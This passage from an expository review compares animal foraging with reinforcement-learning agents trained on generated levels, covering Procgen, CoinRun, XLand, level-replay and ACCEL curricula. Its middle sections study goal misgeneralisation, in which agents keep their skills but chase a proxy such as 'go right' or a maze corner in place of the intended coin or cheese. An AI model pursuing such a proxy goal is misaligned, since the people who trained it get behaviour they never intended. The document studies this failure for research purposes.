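| 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 3.5 | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 1.2 | 0 |

The animal doesn't need to know any of this in advance, because it can keep a running average of what it eats. Suppose it empties the first tree. With a four-minute walk, it has averaged 3.3 fruits a minute, so it will leave the next tree when the yield drops from four fruits a minute to two, which is already the best policy. It adjusts to longer walks without using a map or predicting where any path leads.

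This rule tells an animal when to leave a tree but not where to go next. Simple rules may cover much of that choice too. Villioth, Zuberbühler and Newton-Fisher (2023) found that chimpanzees in two wild communities preferred food patches that were nearby and that they had not visited recently. Patch size made no difference, except to the adult males of one community. Going to the nearest patch not recently visited would produce much of this behaviour, although it requires some memory.

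In *Smarter foragers do not forage smarter* (2024), Hirsch, Kays and colleagues tested whether larger brains lead to better routes among fruit eaters on Barro Colorado Island in Panama. For a few months each year, these animals eat mainly the fruit of one tree species, *Dipteryx oleifera*. The team mapped the flowering trees with drones, put tracking collars on 48 animals and analysed the data from 42. They compared spider monkeys and capuchin monkeys, which have large brains for their size, with two relatives of the raccoon, kinkajous and coatis, which have smaller ones.

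Hirsch and colleagues measured path efficiency by dividing the time an animal spent active in *Dipteryx* trees by the distance it travelled that day. The two monkey species did no better than the coatis and kinkajous, either over the whole day or in the first few hours, when the animals were hungriest. Dividing the average times by the average distances gives about 39 minutes of activity in the trees per kilometre for both spider monkeys and coatis, 26 for kinkajous and 24 for capuchins, which have the largest brains for their size of the four. All four species visited an average of between 4 and 12 of the trees a day, compared with less than one in simulations of random movement, so even the coatis had some effective way of finding fruit.

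This is strong evidence against one step in the argument that eating fruit favours larger brains, namely that a larger brain makes up for the energy it uses by finding shorter routes between trees. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the four species might all plan or might all follow rules. Hirsch and colleagues think rules are the better explanation, at least for capuchins, and cite work in which Charles Janson found no clear evidence of multi-step route planning in primates. The result also comes from one type of fruit in one season, and the animals may differ in how quickly they eat or how much energy they use to travel.

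### Food that is out of sight

The patch-leaving rule works because the animal needs only what is in front of it and a single running average. To walk straight to a tree several hundred metres away, it also has to store the tree's location and whether the tree is likely to have fruit.

Wild primates seem to remember the feeding history of individual trees. Janmaat and colleagues followed mangabey monkeys for up to 100 days and compared trees the group had already emptied with trees that had not yet fruited. Both looked bare, but the monkeys avoided the ones they had emptied. In another study, the researchers recorded which trees a female chimpanzee had fed in, then returned one and two years later. She was more likely to check a tree for fruit if she had fed there often, or had found a large crop there, in earlier years. Chimpanzees that fish for termites also seem to choose a nest in advance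 and bring tools to it, according to *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts* (2023).

Memory alone is not evidence of planning, because an animal can combine it with a simple rule such as "go to the nearest tree that was good last year", which leads it to a place out of sight without predicting anything about the journey. Such rules do badly when a tree's value depends on when the animal arrives and who gets there first. A distant fig tree may be full at dawn and empty an hour later, so a chimpanzee has to take the journey into account before she leaves her nest. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that larger brains might help animals time their visits better, but nobody has tested whether this benefit drove the evolution of brain size. *Dipteryx* trees were poorly suited to detecting better timing, because their fruit ripens over about two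 months and an animal that arrived late one morning could probably come back the next day.

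## What agents learn from procedurally generated levels

Planning helped Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey only in habitats with a certain mix of open and sheltered ground. In a generated game, the programmer decides which features vary from level to level. Agents usually cope with new versions of the features that varied during training, but often fail when other features change.

### What a level generator changes

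*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game designed to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left, dodges moving and stationary obstacles, and collects a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The generator builds each level from a seed, a number that fixes all its random choices, so the same seed always produces the same level. It picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which influences how many sections the level has, how long and high they are, and how often obstacles appear. There are 2<sup>32</sup> seeds, about 4.3 billion, so an agent can meet a new level in nearly every episode.

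Cobbe and colleagues made CoinRun one of the 16 Procgen games the following year. All the games use the same 15 actions and image size, but each has its own generator. The generator chooses backgrounds and how objects look, builds a layout, and usually places things at random among the positions the game allows.

| Game | What the generator changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Platforms, crates and obstacles | The coin is at the far right |
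| Heist | Maze walls, positions of keys and locks | Each key opens locks of its own colour, and a gem lies behind them |
| Miner | Positions of boulders, diamonds and the exit | Boulders fall, and the player must collect the diamonds and leave |
| BigFish | When and where other fish appear | Smaller fish are food and larger ones are deadly |
| Plunder | Which ships are enemies, when and where ships appear | A picture in the corner shows which colour to shoot |
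| BossFight | The boss's health, its attacks, the number of rounds | The boss's shields go down at intervals |

Plunder comes closest to having a changing goal, because the enemy's colour differs between levels. But one rule, "shoot the ships that match the picture", works in every level.

Everything in the right-hand column holds for every level, so gradient descent can build it into the weights. In the earlier example of an animal choosing between two foods, this is like an innate preference that is right in every life, so learning within a life adds nothing. The layout changes, but an agent needs to remember it only in harder variants of games such as Maze and Heist, which show just a small patch around the player. These variants are closer to an ape's situation in a forest. The default games, which most studies use, mainly reward recognising important objects and making the right movements,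 as Cobbe and colleagues say.

### From memorised levels to general rules

To find out how many levels an agent needs, Cobbe and colleagues trained nine agents on CoinRun for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth had an unlimited supply. The researchers then measured each agent's score on new levels without further training. They ran the experiment with a small neural network and again with a larger, deeper one. In the table, a score of 100 means the agent collected the coin in every level.

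| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training levels | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels, both networks did almost perfectly in training but missed a third of the coins on new levels, so much of what they had learned was specific to those 100 levels. As the number of levels grew, the small network's training score fell by about ten points, presumably because it could no longer fit a separate response to each level. The larger network kept its training score, and its score on new levels rose almost to match it.

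Despite having more room to memorise, the larger network generalised much better than the smaller one, but only when the training levels were varied enough. The two networks were equal at 100 levels, and the larger one was 15 points ahead at 2,000.

Agents needed many more levels to generalize in mazes. In RandomMazes, the agent could see only the 9×9 squares around it, and its network had a memory. After training on 1,000 mazes, it scored 92 on those mazes and 68 on new ones. With 16,000 training mazes the gap was still about 12 points, and it closed only somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000. This is likely because few local cues carry over from one maze to another. A monster is dangerous in any level, but the right turn at a junction depends on walls elsewhere in the maze.

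Training on more levels can also improve the score on the training levels themselves. CoinRun-Platforms is a harder game in which coins are scattered around a larger level and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps. Agents scored 10.4 on their training levels when they trained on 1,600 levels, and 16.0 when they trained on an unlimited number. Cobbe and colleagues think the mixture of easy and hard levels acts as a curriculum, in which skills learned on the easy levels help with the rest.

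In the Procgen study, Cobbe and colleagues found the same pattern across most of the 16 games. Agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones, and the smallest network almost completely failed to learn. The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, with each completed level leading to the next, roughly as in the older Atari benchmark. The agents became competent at the first several levels, which looked like progress, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

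### Why mazes are still hard

Researchers have since raised Procgen scores considerably, mostly by changing the network. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) gave the network several recent frames at once, applied its filters across time as well as space, and widened it. The average shortfall from the best possible score fell from 0.58 to 0.36.

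In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) averaged each of the network's feature maps over the whole image before the final layers, which makes the network less sensitive to exactly where an object appears. Their largest network had 35% fewer parameters than the standard design and scored 17% higher on new levels, although it still did better on its training levels than on new ones. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports that, with 500 hard training levels, a penalty on complexity raised final scores on new levels in three games and sped up learning in a fourth.

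These changes make it easier for a network to find rules that apply everywhere, but they have helped least where an agent must find its way. According to *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), Maze and Heist are the hardest Procgen games to generalise in, and for years methods did only slightly better on them than a random walk. In the paper's experiments, networks trained to imitate human players did better on new levels when part of the task had been hidden from those players than when the players were fully informed. Players who can't see everything have to explore, and a way of exploring may carry over to a new maze better than a direct route does.

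Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained agents with an agent that presses buttons at random. After training on 200 easy levels of Heist, agents scored 2.88 on new levels, while random play scored 3.15, a difference within the noise. Training for about three times as long raised the score on the training levels to 6.94, well above chance, but left the score on new levels unchanged, so the agents were learning little beyond those 200 mazes.

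Keshari's results for Miner are odder. Agents scored about five times as much as random play when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities, but less than random play in all six runs when they always took the most probable action. Keshari suggests that always taking the most probable action can leave an agent repeating a mistake that a random move would eventually interrupt. This is a sign that the agents learned only loose tendencies, since an agent that accurately compared the consequences of its actions should do best by taking its top choice. However, Keshari used only a third of the usual training budget, and better-trained agents may behave differently.

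Procgen agents learn to navigate mazes if they train long enough on enough levels. The maze network that Mini and colleagues studied trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. It moved competently through mazes it had never seen, but it could head for the wrong place.

### Agents that ran past the coin

A level generator can vary the layout endlessly and still leave the goal ambiguous. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

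Much of the failure would not have shown in the score alone, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports a repeat of the experiment in which the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent dying or getting stuck less often.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the trained network's actor, which chooses actions, and its critic, whose estimates of the reward still to come guide the actor's training. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let agents pass through the wall at the end of the level, the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going through it all 114 times it got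 there. An agent that planned by comparing the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall, so this agent was following a heuristic closer to "go right".

Agents ignored the coin far less often when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. Going by the figures from the 2023 repeat, an agent that ignores the coin misses it in slightly under half of such levels, so ignoring it would have reduced the total reward by less than 1%.

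Varying the goal's position within a small region taught agents to find it anywhere in CoinRun but not in Maze. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last 20% of the level. In Maze, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese in progressively larger regions around the top right corner, and agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. The results probably differ because the heuristic that works in CoinRun training happens to transfer better. An agent that runs right and takes any coin within reach usually succeeds wherever the coin is, because it passes most places in the level, while an agent that heads for the corner and takes any cheese nearby fails when the cheese is at the other end of the maze. Finding the moved coin is therefore only weak evidence that an agent has learned more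 than a better heuristic.

Other experiments by the same team show how an agent settles on one of several rules that fit its training equally well:

- In one maze game, the target was a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape.
- In a version of Heist that rewards the agent for opening chests, training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the ratio, agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

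Layouts can mislead agents in the same way as goals. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) compared navigation policies each trained on maps from one generator with a policy trained on maps from all of them. Each specialist failed on at least one unfamiliar kind of map. The one trained on sparse maps crashed in clutter, and the one trained on mazes kept up the speed that suited corridors and circled its goal. The policy trained on all the generators succeeded on all four kinds of map. Every specialist had trained on a steady supply of new maps, but this did not make up for the lack of variety between generators.

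In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved that rare exceptions may fail to correct an agent that has learned a shortcut. Suppose the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and the shortcut lead to different behaviour in only a fraction α of the training levels. An agent that always takes the shortcut does perfectly in the other levels and loses at most 1 in each exception, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, it can stop at the shortcut whenever α is no larger than ε. With one exception in 10,000 levels, always taking the shortcut lowers the average reward by at most 0.0001.

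The theorem shows that such a failure is possible, but not how often training will produce it. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels was enough to make it much less common. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, which is how far the agent's expected reward in a level falls short of the best policy's. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is far from the corner, so training would keep selecting such levels until the agent changed. In their grid worlds, existing regret-based methods made agents more robust than random selection did, though some agents still learned the wrong goal.

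The result of moving the coin also makes the comparison with fruit flies more exact. The flies evolved to learn about whichever cue was reliable, and gradient descent likewise builds on whatever stays constant. In CoinRun, the coin was always in the same direction during training, while everything around it changed.

### Inside the maze agent

To study how their maze network chose between the cheese and the top right corner, Mini and colleagues examined the square where the routes to the two diverge.

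The network was more likely to pursue cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. Straight-line distance wouldn't matter to an agent that searched for the shortest route, because the mouse can't walk through walls. The researchers describe the goal as "perceptually activated", meaning that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit of it, as we would expect from a heuristic triggered by a cue.

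The evidence that straight-line distance matters is modest, though. Leaving it out lowered prediction accuracy by less than one percentage point, and in a few similar networks it had no effect or the opposite effect. Mini and colleagues are confident that the number of steps affects the choice but more cautious about straight-line distance. Sensitivity to the number of steps means that the network uses some information about the corridors, which it would not need if it were only attracted to nearby cheese.

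The cheese's distance from the corner had a more consistent effect. Cheese further from the corner was less likely to attract the network, and the same was true of all 12 other networks the researchers compared, including one trained with cheese anywhere in the top right 15×15 squares of the 25×25 grid.

To test whether the eleven channels carry the cheese's position, the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The network's most likely action at the dividing square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The network mostly behaved as if the cheese were where it was in the other maze, but it ignored that position when it was far from the corner.

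The team also recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without the cheese, and subtracted the difference while the network was running. The mouse then behaved in many mazes as if there were no cheese. The same edit worked in another maze if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A similar edit, built from a maze with an open path to the extreme top right, drew the mouse towards that corner. Both edits worked at the same time without interfering. Adding the cheese difference instead of subtracting it did not make the mouse seek cheese more strongly, and subtracting the corner difference did not make it avoid the corner.

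These results fit a network with several partly separate attractions, each with its own trigger, better than one that compares the values of two destinations. A single comparison should respond to edits in both directions. The edits also worked less well for places far from the path to the corner, so the network could not take any square as its goal and find a way there. Its choice of destination seems to depend on heuristics. How it gets there remains open, because Mini and colleagues looked for goals, not for a stored route or a search through the corridors.

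### Adding a planner

Researchers can build a planner into an agent to test whether planning would help, which is a separate question from whether training produces planning. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, did this with MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a world model and searches through it before each move. The model predicts rewards, the value of future situations and the actions the agent is likely to take, rather than images. The results of each search also serve as training data.

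The team compared MuZero with an agent that had the same network design but learned only the value of each action, much like the cached values described earlier. All agents trained on 500 hard levels of each Procgen game. The scores are averages over the 16 games, and a score of 1 is about the best possible.

| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Learns action values only | 0.36 |
| Also learns a model, but does not plan with it | 0.45 |
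| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero, also trained to reconstruct images | 0.57 |
| MuZero, also trained to predict its own future internal states | 0.64 |

MuZero scored 0.14 points higher than the simplest agent. Learning to predict accounted for 0.09 of that gain, even when the agent didn't use its predictions to choose moves. The other 0.05 came from planning, which includes both searching before each move and training on the search results. Anand and colleagues note that very shallow planning, even a single step ahead, may be enough in these games. Better prediction added more than planning did, but only when training was varied. The extra prediction barely helped with 10 levels per game, but helped a lot with 100 or more.

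Planning therefore helps only a little on Procgen, at least on average and with this planner. Based on the simulated prey, this is roughly the result to expect in games where an agent can do fairly well by recognising objects and reacting quickly. Planning may help more in games such as Maze than the average shows.

New tasks were much harder than new levels. Anand and colleagues also used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm in which the arm stays the same but the rewarded action changes, for example from picking up an object to pushing it. After training on ten tasks, MuZero succeeded in 97.6% of attempts at those tasks and 26.5% of attempts at new ones. The agent without a model succeeded in 85.2% of attempts at the training tasks and 6.8% at new ones. After training on 45 tasks, MuZero succeeded in 17.7% of attempts at new tasks, and the agent without a model in 10.8%.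 Training MuZero to reconstruct images, which had helped in Procgen, made little difference in Meta-World.

Planning helped, but even an agent that can predict exactly how the arm will move has to discover what earns reward in the new task. Anand and colleagues suspect that this exploration is the main obstacle. Their model may also have been accurate only for the situations in the training tasks. Ten or 45 hand-designed tasks are a small sample too, given that CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels largely memorised them. A generator that varies goals and rules as well as layouts can supply far more tasks.

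## How open-ended generators make and choose tasks

XLand, a set of simulated 3D worlds from DeepMind, varies goals and rules as well as layouts, and can generate more tasks than any agent could attempt. Most of these tasks would teach a given agent nothing, because it can already do them or has no chance of doing them. XLand's designers therefore also needed a way to choose tasks.

### Novel and learnable

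Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness from the position of an observer who watches a system produce one thing after another, such as aircraft designs, game levels or successive versions of an agent. They call these things artefacts. The observer learns from past artefacts and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t,T) be the observer's error in predicting artefact number T after seeing the first t, and let E stand for an average over chance. A system is open-ended if its artefacts are both novel and learnable:

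- They are novel if, for every t and every T after t, there is a later T′ for which E[ℓ(t,T′)] > E[ℓ(t,T)]. For an observer who stops learning, something harder to predict always lies ahead.
- They are learnable if E[ℓ(t′,T)] < E[ℓ(t,T)] whenever t < t′ < T. Seeing more of the past always makes a given artefact easier to predict.

The table gives made-up errors for a system that meets both conditions. Errors rise along each row, which illustrates novelty, and fall down each column, which illustrates learnability.

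| Artefacts seen so far | Error on artefact 10 | Error on artefact 20 | Error on artefact 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 15 | – | 3 | 5 |
| 25 | – | – | 2 |

A generator that draws every level at random from the same fixed set, as CoinRun does with its 4.3 billion possible levels, fails the first condition. On average, no level is harder to predict than any other, so every row of its table would be flat, however many levels the set contained. Hughes and colleagues use the example of a television that shows random noise. A viewer can learn the statistics of the noise, and after that only chance is left. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of noise, each one is new to the viewer, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next, so the output isn't learnable.

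Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer and the length of observation. A mouse would find a stream of aircraft designs novel but could not learn from it, while a superintelligent alien might understand every design and find none of them new. Hughes and colleagues judge that an agent trained in DeepMind's XLand 2.0 was open-ended to a human observer for about a month of training. The artefacts are successive versions of the agent, and their novelty began to level off as the agent reached the limits of the task space and of its own network.

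This definition does not cover how the agent solves its tasks. An agent that kept collecting unrelated tricks could satisfy it as well as one that learned to plan.

### Building a task in XLand

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues described the first version of XLand in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). Each task combines a world, a goal for every player, and the policies of any co-players.

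The generator chooses the size of a rectangular area and fills it with ramps and with tiles at different heights, under constraints that keep the playable regions connected. It adds movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in black, purple or yellow, and places up to three players. Each player carries one of two gadgets. One freezes an object in place for five seconds, and the other removes an object or a rival for three. A 9×9 grid allows more than 10<sup>16</sup> usable layouts, not counting the objects.

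Goals consist of simple relations between players, objects and floors: near, on, seeing, holding, and the negation of each. One example from Stooke and colleagues offers the player two options. The player can hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or stay near the yellow one while an opponent who isn't holding it is in view. Let φ₁ be 1 when the player holds the purple sphere and 0 otherwise, and define φ₂ (near the yellow sphere), φ₃ (opponent in view) and φ₄ (opponent not holding the yellow sphere) in the same way. The reward at each step is

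r = max[ min(φ₁, φ₂), min(φ₂, φ₃, φ₄) ]

so the player earns 1 whenever either option is fully satisfied. An empty-handed player standing by the yellow sphere earns nothing until an opponent comes into view. It then earns 1 per step, until the opponent picks up the sphere. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. In this first version, the agent receives a coded description of its own goal but not its reward, so it has to judge from what it sees whether it has succeeded.

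About 200 relations are available, which allows more than 10<sup>18</sup> goals made of three options with three relations each, and more than 10<sup>37</sup> two-player games. Games with similar goals also have similar difficulty. Stooke and colleagues define the distance between two goals as the share of possible situations in which one goal gives a reward and the other does not. They prove that a small change to the players' goals causes at most a small change in the share of situations in which no player gets a reward. Easy games are therefore connected to hard ones by many small steps, which helps a gradual curriculum.

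The world and the co-players both change what a goal requires. Suppose two players each want to hold a purple or a yellow sphere. In an open world, the best choice is the nearer sphere. If walls hide the route, the player needs memory, and if the only visible sphere is on a higher floor, the player may need to use another object to reach it. If the co-player takes the purple sphere, the yellow one becomes the better target, and if the co-player tags on sight, the player should hide or tag first. Mugan and MacIver's simulated prey benefited from planning in similar conditions, with some cover and an opponent whose moves mattered.

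The controls, the physics, the gadgets and the set of building blocks stay the same in every task. Gradient descent can build all of these into the weights, as it can with the fixed features of Procgen games.

### Rules that change from task to task

XLand 2.0 makes some of the rules vary too. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team added production rules, each with a condition and a list of new objects. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. A game can have several such rules, and the generator can hide a rule from the player in three ways:

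- It hides a whole rule, so the player knows only that a rule exists.
- It hides one object wherever that object occurs in the rules.
- It hides the relation, so the player knows which objects matter but not whether to hold them, bring them together or do something else.

To make a single-player task, the generator first picks a goal, such as holding a black cube. It then adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger to create the objects in the goal, so the task has a built-in solution. Next, it scatters up to ten distractor objects and adds dead-end rules, which use up objects and produce only distractors. Finally, it chooses at random what to hide.

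In one of the team's hand-written test tasks, the goal is to hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it.

An agent gets several attempts at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between attempts, but the agent keeps its memory. This is meta-reinforcement learning, in which training over many tasks teaches the network to learn a new task from a few attempts.

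This setup comes much closer than Procgen to the condition that Stephens proposed for animals. The hidden rules change between episodes, so no built-in preference for particular objects will always work, but they stay the same within an episode, so an early discovery remains useful. Dead ends also make one choice affect the next, unlike in the example of the animal choosing between two foods. An agent that triggers every rule it finds may lose the means to reach its goal until the next attempt. Both features give an agent reasons to experiment and predict, though a cautious heuristic might also avoid many dead ends.

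The team estimates that there are at least 10<sup>40</sup> possible tasks, given 12 kinds of object, seven kinds of relation and up to five rules. A single rule that turns two objects into three can take 7 × 12 × 12 × 12³ forms, or about 1.7 million, so there are more than 10<sup>29</sup> sets of five such rules.

The possible tasks are less varied than their number might suggest, since many differ only in colour or shape. The agents trained on far fewer than the full number, drawing on a pre-generated pool of 25 billion tasks that combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. XLand 2.0 also has simpler goals than the first version, each with only one relation and no "and" or "or".

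### Dropping tasks that are too easy or too hard

Stooke and colleagues filtered their random tasks with a method called dynamic task generation. Before training on a task, the agent plays it ten times, and so does a control policy that presses buttons at random. The agent trains on the task only if it passes three tests:

1. The agent rarely scores high.
2. The agent nearly always beats the control policy by some margin.
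3. The control policy does badly on average.

Scores run from 0 to 900. The table applies example thresholds from Stooke and colleagues to four made-up tasks. A task passes only if the agent never scores above 450, the agent beats random play by more than 2 points in all ten attempts, and random play averages less than 5.

| Agent's ten scores | Average for random play | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 300 to 800 | 3 | Reject: the agent can already do it |
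| 0 in nine attempts, 12 in one | 0 | Reject: too hard for now |
| 100 to 400 | 150 | Reject: almost any behaviour scores |
| 20 to 200 | 1 | Accept |

The thresholds change during training. Several agents learn in parallel, each with its own thresholds, and when one clearly outperforms another, a copy of it with slightly altered thresholds replaces the weaker one. Later in training, this process shifted the agents towards tasks with stronger co-players, more competitive games, fewer options per goal and more relations that they had to change before receiving any reward, although no rule explicitly favoured those features.

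Stooke and colleagues measured the effect of each part of their method by removing parts and retraining. They scored agents on held-out tasks relative to the best play they knew of and compared the 10th percentile, which is the score an agent matches or exceeds on 90% of tasks. An agent can't raise this percentile by excelling at only a few tasks. Removing dynamic task generation lowered it by about 65%. Removing the copying of better agents lowered it by about 20%, and then also replacing a network component designed around XLand's goals lowered it by about another 30%.

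The agents without the filter still had XLand's full range of worlds, games and opponents. Variety therefore helped them much less without a way to match tasks to their current abilities.

### Replaying the levels with most left to learn

Prioritised level replay records the levels an agent has played and returns to those that still seem instructive. In *Prioritized Level Replay*, Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020) judge this from the network's errors in predicting its own reward, measured at each step by the temporal-difference error. For each step, they add up the errors from there to the end of the episode, giving later errors less weight, then average the absolute values of these sums. If the agent always solves or always fails a level, it learns to predict that result and the errors are small. Large errors point to levels at the edge of its ability, where the results keep changing.

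At the start of each episode, the method either picks a new level or replays an old one, with probability

P = (1 − ρ) P<sub>S</sub> + ρ P<sub>C</sub>

P<sub>S</sub> favours levels with high scores, P<sub>C</sub> favours levels that the agent has not played for a while, whose scores may be out of date, and ρ is the weight given to P<sub>C</sub>. Suppose three old levels, A, B and C, are ranked from highest score to lowest. If each level's weight is one divided by its rank, P<sub>S</sub> is 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. If the agent last played them one, two and seven episodes ago, P<sub>C</sub> is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. With ρ at 0.1, the method replays A 50% of the time, B 27% and C 23%, compared with 18% for C if only scores counted.

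Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game. Their training method significantly improved scores on new levels in 10 of the 16 games without changing the levels or the network.

Later work treats the score as an estimate of regret, the shortfall from the best policy. Regret is a better guide than low reward alone, because an impossible level gives every policy a low reward but has zero regret. However, the best policy's reward is unknown on most levels, and prediction error can be a poor substitute for regret. If a hidden coin toss decides whether a level gives a reward of 0 or 1, the agent's prediction will always be off by about half a point, even though no policy could do better and regret is therefore zero. A curriculum that relied on prediction errors alone could keep returning to this level, as in the noisy-television problem.

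*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) extended the method and added a guarantee. The agent trains only on replayed levels, and new random levels serve only to find candidates worth replaying. If the agent and the curriculum reach a state where neither can improve against the other, the agent has the smallest possible worst-case regret. The guarantee applies only in that state, which such systems do not always reach.

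The Adaptive Agents Team adapted this version of level replay for XLand 2.0. They scored each task on the agent's last attempt only, so that the curriculum favoured tasks the agent still did badly on after a chance to learn. They compared it with uniform random sampling and with an updated form of dynamic task generation whose control policy takes no actions. Both methods strongly outperformed random sampling on held-out tasks, and level replay outperformed dynamic task generation, especially when agents had more attempts at each task. Both methods began with simple tasks and moved to more complex ones. The team ran each comparison with only one random seed because results had varied little between runs.

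Newer curricula still rely on level replay. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) scores levels by prediction error and by how long ago the agent played them, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same kind of weighting to choose which levels to replay.

### Editing tasks while agents learn

Level replay can only choose among the levels that a random generator happens to produce. As the agent improves and the space of levels grows, useful random levels become rare. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, therefore added a step that edits levels, in a method called ACCEL:

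1. Start with simple levels, such as an empty room.
2. Train the agent on a level with high estimated regret.
3. Make a few small random changes, such as adding or removing a block or moving the goal.
4. Let the agent play the edited level without learning from it, and estimate the regret.
5. Keep the edited level for later training if the estimate is high enough.

The method assumes that small edits usually change regret only slightly, so editing one useful level should produce others. Small edits can still change what the agent has to do. Three descendants of one maze looked almost the same from the starting point, but the agent had to explore in a different direction in each.

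Parker-Holder and colleagues found that ACCEL, which adds edits to level replay, improved results in mazes and in a 2D obstacle course for a two-legged walker. Starting from simple levels helped more in the obstacle course than in the mazes. On a varied set of very hard held-out courses, ACCEL agents succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 1% for agents trained with level replay alone.

The maze results are more relevant to planning. In 51×51 mazes, much larger than any in training, ACCEL agents reached the goal 53% of the time, compared with 25% for agents trained with level replay. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand rule, which means keeping to the wall on their left. Although the curriculum had kept producing mazes that the agent handled badly, the agent still learned a rule that needs no map.

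ACCEL borrows the idea of evolving levels from POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues tested on a similar obstacle course in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019). POET keeps a population of courses, each paired with its own agent. According to *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021), POET mutates courses whose agents have passed a minimum score, trains each agent on its own course, and occasionally tests every agent on every course. If another agent does better on a course than the course's own agent, a copy of the better agent replaces it.

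These transfers were essential for solving POET's hardest courses. Wang and colleagues found that agents could not learn those courses by training on them from scratch or by following a direct sequence of gradually harder versions. Skills learned on one course could help agents solve another, but nobody could have predicted which courses would help.

POET produces a set of specialists, while ACCEL trains a single agent for all its levels, so ACCEL is closer to a test of whether variety produces general ability. Parker-Holder and colleagues report that ACCEL also reached levels of comparable difficulty with less than 0.5% of POET's training steps. Both methods can only explore what their designers allowed them to vary. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off once its agents can handle every terrain that its settings can describe, and *Enhanced POET* (2020) also names the original obstacle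 course as a limitation.

### Environments that language models write

Having a language model write the environment removes some of those limits. *AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) expands a short theme into a description of goals, rules and rewards. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, then turn the description into a working environment and a program that generates its levels. An environment costs $4.12 to make on average.

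The code has three layers. The first holds the rules and rewards, the second determines how much of the world the agent can see, and the third turns that information into text or images. The programming interface stays the same, so researchers can change one layer without changing the others. In 8 of the 36 environments in the final collection, the wording contradicts the rules. For example, poison might restore health while water reduces it. A language model's prior knowledge then works like an innate preference that is wrong for its current environment, and the model has to learn from experience.

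Because the rules vary so much, AutoEnv cannot build a solution into each task in the way XLand 2.0 does, and has to check afterwards. It puts each environment through three checks:

1. A simple agent plays for a short time, to reveal crashes.
2. The environment's own checking program tests generated levels, for example for whether the player can reach the goal.
3. A stronger and a weaker language model both play. If the weaker one consistently earns more, the system treats the rewards as close to random and discards the environment.

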